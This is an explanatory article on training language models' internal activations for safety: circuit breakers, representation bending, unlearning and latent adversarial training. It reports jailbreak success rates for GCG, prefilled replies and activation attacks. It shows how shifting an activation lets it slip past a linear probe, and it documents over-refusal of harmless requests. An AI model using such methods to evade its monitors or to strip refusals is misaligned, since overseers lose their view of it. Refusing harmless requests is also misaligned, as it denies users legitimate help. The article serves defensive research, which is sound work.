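# Safety training on a model's internal representations: circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and refusal-direction hardening

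## What are a model's internal representations, and why train on them for safety?

Safety training on internal representations is a group of methods that make a language model harder to misuse by targeting the numbers it computes while processing text. In most safety training, developers score only what the model writes and adjust the model until its writing improves. The methods in this group instead apply the training signal to the intermediate numbers, or disturb those numbers during training, in the hope that the model will then withstand requests that nobody anticipated when assembling the training data. The main families are circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and refusal-direction hardening.

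### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Training sets the model's weights, which stay fixed when the model is used. The activations are the vectors those weights produce for a particular text, so they change with every prompt.

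Each layer adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a vector x that enters a layer and becomes x + Attention(x), to which the MLP's output is then added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the running sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and whatever one layer writes there persists until another layer removes it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that because the contributions add up, any component can influence any later one, even many layers further on.

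This makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene. Halfway through the model's layers, it consists of one vector per token, and the remaining layers process the text using only those vectors.

### Directions and probes

A single number in the residual stream usually has no meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions that correspond to concepts. The common hypothesis is that a model represents a concept such as truth, sentiment or the language of a text as a direction in activation space, and that activations further along that direction contain more of the concept.

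A very simple way to look for such a line is to average a model's activations on texts that have the property, average those on texts that lack it, and subtract one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions on each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. When they removed the resulting refusal direction from a model's activations, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. So the direction partly controls refusal, rather than only correlating with it.

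A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from activations. The linear version computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a vector of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and a positive score means that the property is present. Suppose activations had only three dimensions, and training had produced w = (0.6, −0.4, 1.0) and b = −1. For h = (2, −1, 0.5) the score is 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.1, and the probe flags the token. For h = (0.5, 1, 0.2) it is 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.9, and the probe stays silent. The probe is also blind to a great deal. The activation (3, 0.5, 0.5) is a long way from the first one and still scores exactly 1.1, because the two differ only at right angles to w.

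Researchers deliberately keep probes simple. Lee and Kondor (2026) warn in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that when a classifier is rich enough, its success may reflect what the probe learned more than what the model's activations contained. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses more elaborate probes, applying the same formula to a nonlinear transformation of h instead of h. It also combines 16 probes at one layer, so that a token counts as harmful or dishonest if any of them fires.

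A latent monitor is any detector that scores a model's activations for an unwanted property, and a probe is the simplest kind. Latent monitors add little computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best probes for cyber-misuse matched a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind has since put such probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. The paper also reports that the probes were fragile when inputs differed from the training data, especially when inputs were much longer. Its techniques did little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with the defense in mind.

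Other developers rely on the same idea. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens every exchange with a linear probe and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. OpenAI serves its GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra models with activation classifiers for sensitive domains. It also describes a monitoring system for its own training and internal use that runs such classifiers at every token the model samples. Anything that makes activations harder to read would therefore weaken safeguards already in use.

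### Refusal training and the attackers it faces

Refusal training is the usual way to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing rather than complying, and the loss depends only on the text. Refusal training is seldom the only protection. OpenAI describes trained refusals as one layer, alongside system-level classifiers and later detection of abuse.

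A jailbreak is an input strategy that gets a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers measure jailbreaks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model fulfills under a given attack. ASR depends on the judge that decides what counts as fulfilling a request, and on easily overlooked details of the set-up, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal in Meta's Llama-2 7B by editing its weights, and measured an ASR of 22.6% with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it.

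The attacker's level of access matters at least as much. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested a refusal-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, at several levels of access. The model fulfilled 12.4% of the harmful requests when no attack was used.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker does with it | ASR in the tests of Zou and colleagues |
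|---|---|---|
| The prompt only | Rewords, disguises or translates the request, or adds optimized text | 3.7% to 44.5% across six attacks |
| The start of the reply | Supplies opening words that already comply | 84.9% |
| Input embeddings | Sets the input vectors to values that no real text produces | 80.4% |
| Activations | Shifts the residual stream partway through the computation | 91.2% |
| Weights | Retrains or edits the model | Not part of this comparison |

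Two of the six prompt attacks were less effective than simply asking. The 44.5% figure is for GCG, which uses a model's gradients to compute text to append to the request. The attacker types only text, but needs the weights of this model or a similar one to prepare it. Users of a hosted model normally control the prompt and, on some services, the start of the reply. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can attack at every level in the table. Zou and colleagues call the embedding attack unrealistically strong, and include it and the activation attack to represent the worst case.

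The jump from prompts to prefilled replies is a clue to what refusal training changes. In a talk, Zou (*Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*) describes refusal as something like a classification at the start. Once an attacker gets past it, the model moves through well-connected harmful states to a complete answer, because refusal training never changed those states.

### The argument for working on activations

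One response is adversarial training, which means collecting jailbreaks and training the model to resist them. But people can ask for the same dangerous instructions in many ways, and a model that has learned to resist one may still comply with another. Zou and colleagues report results for R2D2, a version of Mistral 7B that its developers had trained against GCG. GCG succeeded against R2D2 7.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for a refusal-trained Mistral. The gap was much smaller under TAP, which uses prompts refined by another language model (68.7% against 85.8%). R2D2 also scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality (6.0 against 7.6). The two models also differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training against GCG, but the uneven protection is what we would expect if R2D2 had mostly learned to resist that one attack.

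Many prompts can lead to the same harmful output. If the model has to pass through certain internal states to write that output, training on activations can target those states, so the developer doesn't have to foresee the prompt. The developer then has to collect examples of harmful text, which is a better-defined task than collecting every prompt that could produce it. Zou and colleagues also argue that because a model writes a long answer one token at a time, an attacker has to keep control at every step. A defense that acts throughout generation therefore has many chances to interrupt the answer, while refusal at the start has only one.

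"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" even claims that the representation behind a harmful output is independent of the attack that elicited it. Its argument for training on representations depends mostly on this empirical claim.

### Do harmful processes share a representation?

The argument works only if harmful processes share a compact, recognizable representation. If writing malware and writing hate speech used unrelated activations, training on examples of one would not prevent the other. If harmful and harmless chemistry produced the same activations, a defense that disrupted the harmful kind would also disrupt the harmless kind.

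The best evidence in favor comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers scored each weight by how much it helped the model produce harmful answers, excluded the weights that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the top scorers to zero. Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters sharply cut harmful output under several strong jailbreaks. Most general abilities survived, though the models became more cautious and refused too often. Removing weights identified from malware examples alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The same method did not separate factual knowledge from other abilities, which shows that it doesn't find a separable set of weights for every target.

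This only partly supports the assumption. The separation shows up mainly in models that have already had alignment training, it concerns weights whereas the defenses work on activations, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely brought the behavior back. The pruned models could also still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, so producing harmful text and recognizing a harmful request are apparently separate abilities.

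That last point complicates the rest of the evidence, most of which concerns recognition of harm. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted a single direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of 12 small models. A randomly chosen harmful prompt scored above a randomly chosen harmless one about 98% of the time, even in models whose refusal direction had been removed. But there may be no single harm direction, since two reasonable ways of summarizing the same layer's activations gave directions 73° apart (90° would mean they were unrelated), and both detected harm well.

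A single direction does not fully capture refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that the directions were geometrically distinct. Those for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability. Steering a model with any of the directions had much the same effect, which suggests they have something in common, but removing one left other components of refusal in place.

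A model's internal recognition of harm looks weakest when judged on whether it holds up across different attacks. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that in most of the models it tested, successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 38 activation-based detectors on 15 models, using prompts reworded to differ from the training data. At the end of the user's instruction, the signal was largely independent of whether the model went on to refuse, but the detectors did no better than classifiers that saw only the text. Just before the reply, the detectors caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. However, that gain tracked the model's decision to refuse, so a jailbreak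 that changes the decision should also remove much of the signal.

These findings don't refute the case for training on activations, because a defense can act on the activations that produce the harmful answer and leave those on the prompt alone. But good probe results on prompts are weak evidence for such a defense. The work on pruned weights is more relevant, and it suggests a shared mechanism that a determined attacker with access to the weights can rebuild.

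### Three families and two worries

The three families depend on this assumption to different degrees. Circuit breakers depend on it most, since they train the model to shift its activations on harmful text away from their original values so that harmful generation breaks down. Latent adversarial training depends on it less. An adversary perturbs the activations during training, and the model learns to behave well despite these changes. Refusal-direction hardening starts from the refusal direction and trains or edits the model to keep refusing after an attacker removes that direction, an attack known as abliteration.

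The first worry about all of these methods is that they break under attack. A defense that does well against a fixed list of jailbreaks may still fail against an attack designed for it, or against an attacker with more access than the tests assumed. Zou said in his talk that an attacker with full access to his team's hardened model could probably still get around its defenses, for instance by fine-tuning it.

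The second is that training on activations makes the signals that auditors rely on less reliable. When asked whether internal measurements of honesty were robust enough to train against, Zou gave the familiar warning that a measurement stops being a good one when it becomes the target. A small change can be enough. The three-dimensional probe above gave its first activation, (2, −1, 0.5), a score of 1.1. If training moves that activation to (1.55, −0.7, −0.25), the score falls to −0.04 and the probe no longer flags it, even if the model still writes the same harmful text.

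## How do circuit breakers work, and what did their first tests show?

Circuit breakers grew out of representation engineering, a line of research from 2023 on reading and controlling a model's behavior through its activations. Zou and colleagues took two tools from it, control vectors and Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA). A control vector is a direction added to the activations while the model is running. Arditi and colleagues used one to make Gemma refuse to discuss yoga. LoRRA instead builds the change into the model by training small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, with a loss on the activations.

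### The unlearning method behind circuit breakers

The loss came from work on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, as stand-ins for knowledge that could help someone carry out an attack. Its first unlearning method still used a meaningful direction. The researchers recorded activations for a prompt calling the model a novice at, say, penetration testing, subtracted those for a prompt calling it an expert, and trained the model to shift toward the novice side on hazardous texts. The method behind the published results, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), uses a random direction instead. Its loss is

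L = ‖h′(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h′(retain) − h(retain)‖²

where h is an activation of the frozen original model at a chosen layer and h′ is the matching activation of the model in training. The forget texts contain the hazardous knowledge, and the retain texts are general material. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets the length of the target. So the first term drags activations on hazardous text toward the same meaningless point, and the second keeps everything else where it was.

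On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU cut accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, only fell from 58.1% to 57.1%, but it dropped much more on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which are close to the subjects RMU targeted. The researchers also tried GCG, the gradient-based attack, on one biosecurity and one cybersecurity question. It extracted the answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500.

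Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for the gibberish in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. They argue mathematically that pushing activations toward a random vector lowers the model's confidence in its next tokens, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) compares RMU to a switch because, once a hazardous concept appears, the activations of all later tokens become distorted.

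RMU's weak point is the constant c. Huu-Tien and colleagues found that RMU works less well in middle and later layers, and proposed Adaptive RMU to fix this. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes Adaptive RMU as adjusting c according to the length of the activation being displaced.

### The two training sets

In June 2024 Zou and colleagues extended RMU from hazardous knowledge to harmful behavior in general. They called the resulting family of methods circuit breakers, and its main method representation rerouting (RR). RR requires a circuit-breaker set of text that should trigger a breakdown and a retain set of text that should not.

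To build the circuit-breaker set, the team had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers across many categories. They discarded every sample whose wording overlapped heavily with HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to use for testing. The retain set combines ordinary conversations from UltraChat with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake. For Llama-3, the team added examples of the model refusing harmful requests.

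The training data for Llama-3 also included harmful answers without the requests that had prompted them. Llama-3 has learned to refuse, so a harmful request at the start of a training text may put it into a refusing state. If so, the activations that follow poorly represent what happens when the model writes harmful text, and pushing the model away from those activations risks damaging its refusals. An answer on its own roughly reproduces the model's state after a successful jailbreak, when it is partway through harmful text without having refused. The training data for Mistral-7B included neither addition, because that model has no comparable refusal mechanism to preserve.

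### The loss, step by step

At each step, training draws a batch from both sets and runs it through two models: the frozen original and a copy with LoRA adapters. It compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. On the circuit-breaker text the loss is

L_s = ReLU( h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖) )

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two activations. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so this loss stops changing the new activation once it is at right angles to the old one.

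Suppose the original model's activation on some harmful text is (4, 3), which has length 5. Before training, the copy produces the same activation and the loss is 1. After some training, it produces (0, 5). The dot product is 4·0 + 3·5 = 15, the lengths multiply to 25, and the loss is 15/25 = 0.6. Later it produces (−6, 8). The dot product is −24 + 24 = 0, so the loss is 0. The activation's length has doubled from 5 to 10, but the loss depends only on the angle, so (−3, 4) would also give a loss of 0.

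The retain loss is the ordinary (L2) distance between the two models' activations on harmless text:

L_r = ‖h − h′‖

If an activation drifts from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2.4), the retain loss is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Unlike the cosine, this distance measures changes in the activation's length as well as its direction.

The total is L = c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r, and training adjusts the adapters to reduce it. The weights shift over the T training steps according to c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T:

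| Point in training | c_s (breaking) | c_r (retaining) | Values for Llama-3, where α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (t = 0) | α | 0 | 10 and 0 |
| Middle (t = T/2) | 0.75α | 0.25α | 7.5 and 2.5 |
| End (t = T) | 0.5α | 0.5α | 5 and 5 |

With a breaking loss of 0.6 and a retain loss of 0.5, the total loss would be 6.0 at the start of training, 5.75 in the middle and 5.5 at the end. The retain loss, which measures drift on harmless text, would contribute nothing to the first total and 2.5 to the last. Training therefore first breaks up the harmful activations almost regardless of side effects, then puts increasing weight on repairing those side effects. The two weights always add up to α, so α scales the whole loss and the schedule alone sets the balance between the two terms.

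Training a model with circuit breakers takes little compute. Zou and colleagues trained each model for 150 steps with a batch size of 16, which took 20 minutes on a single A100 GPU.

The loss specifies only what the new activation should not resemble, so a model with circuit breakers often doesn't refuse in the normal sense. Under a strong attack, it commonly starts on the harmful answer and then lapses into meaningless text before it reaches the dangerous part.

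### Results on chat models

Zou and colleagues tested the models on harmful requests from HarmBench, without any attack and under nine different attacks. They used HarmBench's classifier to evaluate the replies and checked its results by hand. The table gives attack success rates in percent for some of these settings. In the PAIR attack, another language model repeatedly rewords the request.

| Setting | Llama-3-8B | with RR | Mistral-7B | with RR |
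|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Prefilled reply | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Input embeddings | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| Activations | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| Average of all ten settings | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

MT-Bench scores barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3 and from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral. The average score on six knowledge and reasoning tests fell by half a point for Llama-3 and stayed the same for Mistral.

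The prefilling result is the most informative. Refusal training offers little protection against prefilling, yet RR cut the ASR by more than 80 points on both models, its second-largest drop on each. That fits the claim that RR changes the states in which the model writes harmful text. The comparison with R2D2, the Mistral model trained against GCG, also fits that claim. R2D2 did slightly better than RR against GCG and translated requests, but its average ASR across all settings was 31.7%, more than three times RR's.

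RR was trained without any of these attacks. But the team chose its training settings using results on ready-made attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set, so the defense wasn't developed entirely independently of the benchmark. The prefilled replies were generic openings, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that openings written for the specific request can work better. Stronger attacks were later much more successful.

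The team also released Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. Its attack success rate was 0% in every setting except the embedding attack, where it was 7.9%, and its MT-Bench score rose to 8.21. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of circuit breakers from that of Cygnet's other methods.

### Images and agents

Attacks on models that accept images can be especially hard to stop, because an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly until the model complies. Zou and colleagues applied RR to the language part of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which answers questions about images, and left its image encoder unchanged. They tested the resulting model on 133 pairs of a harmful prompt and an image, and labeled the replies by hand.

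To test agents, the team wrote 100 requests to take a harmful action through a function call, such as sending a fraudulent email. In the harder version, the model's reply had to begin with the function's name, which works much like a prefilled reply. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. In both tests, the team also tried the original model with a prompt telling it to avoid harmful responses. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests the model fulfilled.

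| Setting | Original model | With safety prompt | With RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, unaltered | 77.4 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| Images, adversarially altered | 91.0 | 96.2 | 14.3 |
| Agent, direct request | 58 | 29 | 8 |
| Agent, forced function call | 82 | 78 | 14 |

The safety prompt helped a lot when nobody was attacking but hardly at all under attack, whereas RR kept most of its benefit. RR had little effect on ordinary image and function-calling benchmarks. Before running these tests, however, the team had added harmful image conversations and harmful function calls to the circuit-breaker set. The results therefore show that the method works on new kinds of model when developers supply suitable examples, but not that circuit breakers trained on chat text would protect an agent.

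### Which ingredients mattered

Zou and colleagues changed one part of the training recipe at a time and measured the average attack success rate over six attack settings. On Llama-3, adding the answers without requests lowered the rate from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set lowered it further to 0.6% but made the model less capable, so the team kept the refusals and accepted the 2.5% rate.

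The choice of loss had a larger effect. On Llama-3, training failed to converge with RMU's loss and with a loss that pulled activations toward random directions centered on zero. A variant with random vectors whose entries were all positive did converge, but left the ASR at 9.7%, with the same MT-Bench score as RR. On Mistral, RMU's loss converged and gave a lower average ASR than RR (2.8% against 7.0%), but also a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5). These results suggest that the cosine loss trains more reliably and preserves more capability, but doesn't always give the strongest protection.

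Another experiment bears on the assumption that harmful processes share a representation. The team split the circuit-breaker set into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model was best protected against the category it had trained on, and its protection against the others depended largely on how similar they were to that category. Training on a broad category such as harmful and illegal activities generalized better than training on cybercrime. The choice of training category mattered less for Mistral.

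This narrows the claim that circuit breakers work regardless of the attack. Protection is weaker against harms missing from the training set, so a developer needs to foresee roughly what kinds of harm attackers will seek, though it may not need to foresee their prompts.

### The cost to harmless requests

Zou and colleagues claim protection "without sacrificing utility" in the abstract of the NeurIPS 2024 version of their paper. The benchmark scores support this for knowledge, reasoning and conversation. They provide little evidence about over-refusal, which has to be measured on harmless requests that an overly cautious model might refuse.

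Zou and colleagues measured how often the models refused harmless requests, using 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted incoherent replies as refusals too. With circuit breakers, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and nearly tripled on Llama-3, from 2.2% to 6.2%. They point out that Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, refused 20.6%.

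An independent check in July 2024 found a much larger rise in refusals of harmless requests. Circuit breakers raised the public Llama-3 model's refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming. Claude 3 Opus refused only 9% of the same prompts. On WildChat, the rate rose from 5.5% to 9%, roughly reproducing the original finding. The results evidently differ because OR-Bench consists of prompts close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. Most WildChat requests are nowhere near it, so even a large shift of that boundary changes the refusal rate by only a few points. Some of the model's mistakes on OR-Bench were quite crude. For example, it refused to help someone who was struggling to breathe with Covid and had asked how to get treatment without breaking the law.

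Over-refusal matters even to people who would accept a model that turns down suspicious-sounding requests, because it affects how we should read the safety results. Any model will block more attacks if it treats more requests as harmful, so part of the fall in attack success rate (ASR) may reflect a lower threshold for breaking off a response rather than a better ability to tell harmful from harmless text.

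Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, found the same problem on a different data set. The original Llama-3 complied with 92.0% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, while the public circuit-breaker version complied with 52.4%. Compliance on XSTest hardly changed, but XSTest was part of the retain set, so this mainly shows that the model had learned to handle those questions.

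When Yousefpour and colleagues trained circuit breakers on their own data, compliance with harmless WildJailbreak prompts recovered to 89.2%, and the average attack success rate (ASR) stayed close to the public model's (8.6% against 8.0%). This suggests that much of the over-refusal came from the training text rather than the loss. However, the test favored the retrained model, because its training data came partly from WildJailbreak and included harmless prompts from it. On Mistral, the retrained version also complied more often with harmless prompts, but its ASR was higher than the public model's (19.2% against 11.7%).

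There is also reason to expect some over-refusal from any method of this type. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three models to separate harmful prompts from plainly harmless ones. The probes classified OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless but look alarming, much as they classified the harmful prompts. If the activations for these prompts are close to those for harmful ones, a loss that moves the harmful activations will tend to move the others too, unless the retain set keeps them in place.

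### Later versions of the loss

RR's formula measures only the angle between old and new activations. It doesn't specify where the harmful activations should end up or require the trained model to keep harmful and harmless activations apart.

Representation bending (RepBend), the method that Yousefpour and colleagues propose, addresses the first two gaps with a loss of four terms:

L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β·cos(A_u) + γ·KL

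Here v_s is the change in activations on safe text, which training keeps small, and v_u is the change on harmful answers, which training makes large. The third term is the average cosine similarity among the new activations on harmful requests, including some requests followed by refusals. Because of the minus sign, training makes these activations more similar, which is meant to produce consistent refusals instead of random text. The last term penalizes changes from the original model's next-token probabilities on safe text.

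In the earlier example, moving the activation from (4, 3) to (0, 5) covers a distance of about 4.5, and moving it from (4, 3) to (−6, 8) covers about 11.2. RR's loss is already zero at (−6, 8), so it doesn't push the activation any further. RepBend still rewards a move to (−12, 16), about 20.6 from the starting point, and continues to reward greater distances without limit.

In tests by Yousefpour and colleagues, RepBend reduced the average attack success rate across eight kinds of attack to 3.1% on Llama-3 and about 3.2% on Mistral. Llama-3 trained with RepBend complied with 89.2% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, the same share as Llama-3 with the circuit breakers they retrained. They acknowledge that the method can be sensitive to the weights of its four loss terms and that the trained models sometimes still produce gibberish.

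Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, trace the training difficulties to the unlimited reward for distance, so researchers have to choose carefully when to stop training. They also found that the public RepBend version of Llama-3 scored 49% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, compared with 75% for the original model. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Yousefpour and colleagues, whose average over eight capability tests, including GSM8K, fell by only 1.2 points. A 26-point drop on GSM8K would by itself lower that average by 3.3 points. Differences in how the two groups prompted the model may explain part of the gap.

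Simko and colleagues replace both losses with one from contrastive learning, which trains a model to place similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart. For a harmful text, their triplet loss is

L_h = ReLU( d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m )

where d is a distance, p is the average of the new harmful activations in the batch, and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the new activation is closer to p than to its old position by at least m. In the running example, let p be (−5, 7) and m be 5. At (0, 5) the distance to p is 5.4 and the distance to the old activation is 4.5, so the loss is 5.4 − 4.5 + 5 = 5.9. At (−6, 8) the distances are 1.4 and 11.2, the sum is negative, and the loss is zero. Training then has nothing to gain from moving the activation further, which removes RepBend's runaway incentive. A matching term for harmless text keeps its activations close to their old values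 and far from p.

Simko and colleagues compare what the three losses explicitly ask for:

| Aim | RR | RepBend | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep harmless activations near their old values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Move harmful activations away from their old values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gather harmful activations together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate harmful activations from harmless ones | No | No | Yes |

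A model that already refuses plain harmful requests may not produce its most dangerous activations in response to them. A second version of circuit breakers addresses this problem in the data by adding a small attack network, which alters the activations during training to bring out harmful answers. The defense is then trained on the results.

On Llama-3, an embedding attack succeeded on 29.3% of requests against circuit breakers, 39.0% against RepBend, 12.2% against the triplet model and 4.9% against the version with the attack network. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed within about a point of the original model's. The improvement takes more computation, up to 12 hours on an H200 GPU for the version with the attack network. Mistral remained easier to attack than Llama-3. The capability benchmarks in this comparison do not test for over-refusal.

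Those success rates come from the StrongREJECT judge. With HarmBench's judge, the same attack succeeded against circuit breakers 90.2% of the time. Simko and colleagues attribute the difference to the HarmBench judge's tendency to score a response on its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. This affects circuit breakers more than most defenses, because their typical failure is a compliant opening followed by gibberish. It also makes the 90.2% hard to compare with the 9.6% that Zou and colleagues reported for an embedding attack, whose results they checked by hand. Simko and colleagues also gave the attacker six attempts with different settings and counted the most harmful result.

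To reduce over-refusal, Zhang and colleagues adjust the strength of the loss on each harmful sample according to how closely it resembles harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They also put some harmful text before the refusals in the training data, so that the model learns to base its refusals on more context. They report a better trade-off between safety and over-refusal than existing defenses. One of those defenses, which they call RB (probably RepBend), had an attack success rate of 5.5% on Llama-3 but refused 76% of harmless prompts.

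More recent work questions whether pushing activations apart is necessary. *RefusalGuard* (2026) assumes that an aligned model already organizes its activations in a way that supports refusal. Its method is meant to preserve that structure while developers fine-tune the model for other purposes. The paper uses circuit breakers and RepBend as baselines.

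## How does latent adversarial training work?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to reach a low loss while an adversary disturbs its activations. The adversary is an optimization procedure that the developer runs during training. As in refusal training, the loss depends only on the text the model writes, whereas circuit breakers put a loss on the activations themselves.

### Adversarial training and the cost of searching for prompts

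Ordinary adversarial training nests one optimization inside another:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L( model_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the correct output, and L is the loss. The inner maximization searches for the change δᵢ, no larger than ε, that most increases the loss on each input. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on these changed inputs. The method suits images because pixel values are continuous and the gradient of the loss shows which way to change each one.

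Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so finding the most effective attack text to append to a request means searching through combinations whose number grows exponentially with the length of the text. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) calculated how much computation this took for R2D2, the Mistral-based model trained against the GCG attack. Each adversarial example required 2,565 forward passes, which compute the model's output, and 5 backward passes, which compute gradients. A single update of the weights took about 26 minutes on one A100 GPU.

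### From imagined inputs to altered activations

Some failures have triggers that no search would find, however fast. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) gives an example from Paul Christiano. Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number with no known factorization at the time. An adversary looking for the bad behavior would have to factor the number first. But someone might eventually publish the factors, and the model would then misbehave in use.

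Christiano's remedy was to make the adversary's task easier by letting it produce a "pseudo-input", such as the description "an input that contains the factors", instead of an actual input. Hubinger gives two conditions for this to work. The model must still be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and the adversary must be able to find a bad pseudo-input easily if one exists.

A state of the model's activations can play this role. If a model switches to bad behavior after recognizing the factors, something in its activations must differ when the factors are present, and an adversary with access to the activations can produce that difference without factoring anything. Adam Jermyn proposed this form of training in 2022. The adversary needs limits, because otherwise it can always succeed, for example by pushing the last layer's activations toward a forbidden word.

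*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) credits the posts by Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn for the idea and tests it on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Computer-vision researchers had already trained models on perturbed activations, mainly as a defense against ordinary attacks on images that took little compute. Casper and colleagues wanted to protect against failures that developers had not foreseen. They did not aim to stop attackers who can edit activations.

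### The objective and the inner loop

LAT splits the model at a chosen layer. The lower part, f, turns the text into activations, and the upper part, g, turns those activations into an output. The objective is then

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ), with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε

The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is where δᵢ enters. The L2 norm ‖δᵢ‖₂ is the perturbation's ordinary length. The activations are continuous, so projected gradient descent can find a damaging perturbation in a few steps:

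1. Run the prompt through f and record the activations.
2. Add the current perturbation, run the result through g, and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, and move the perturbation a short step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the perturbation is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction. This is the projection.
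5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then hold the perturbation still and update the weights to lower the loss.

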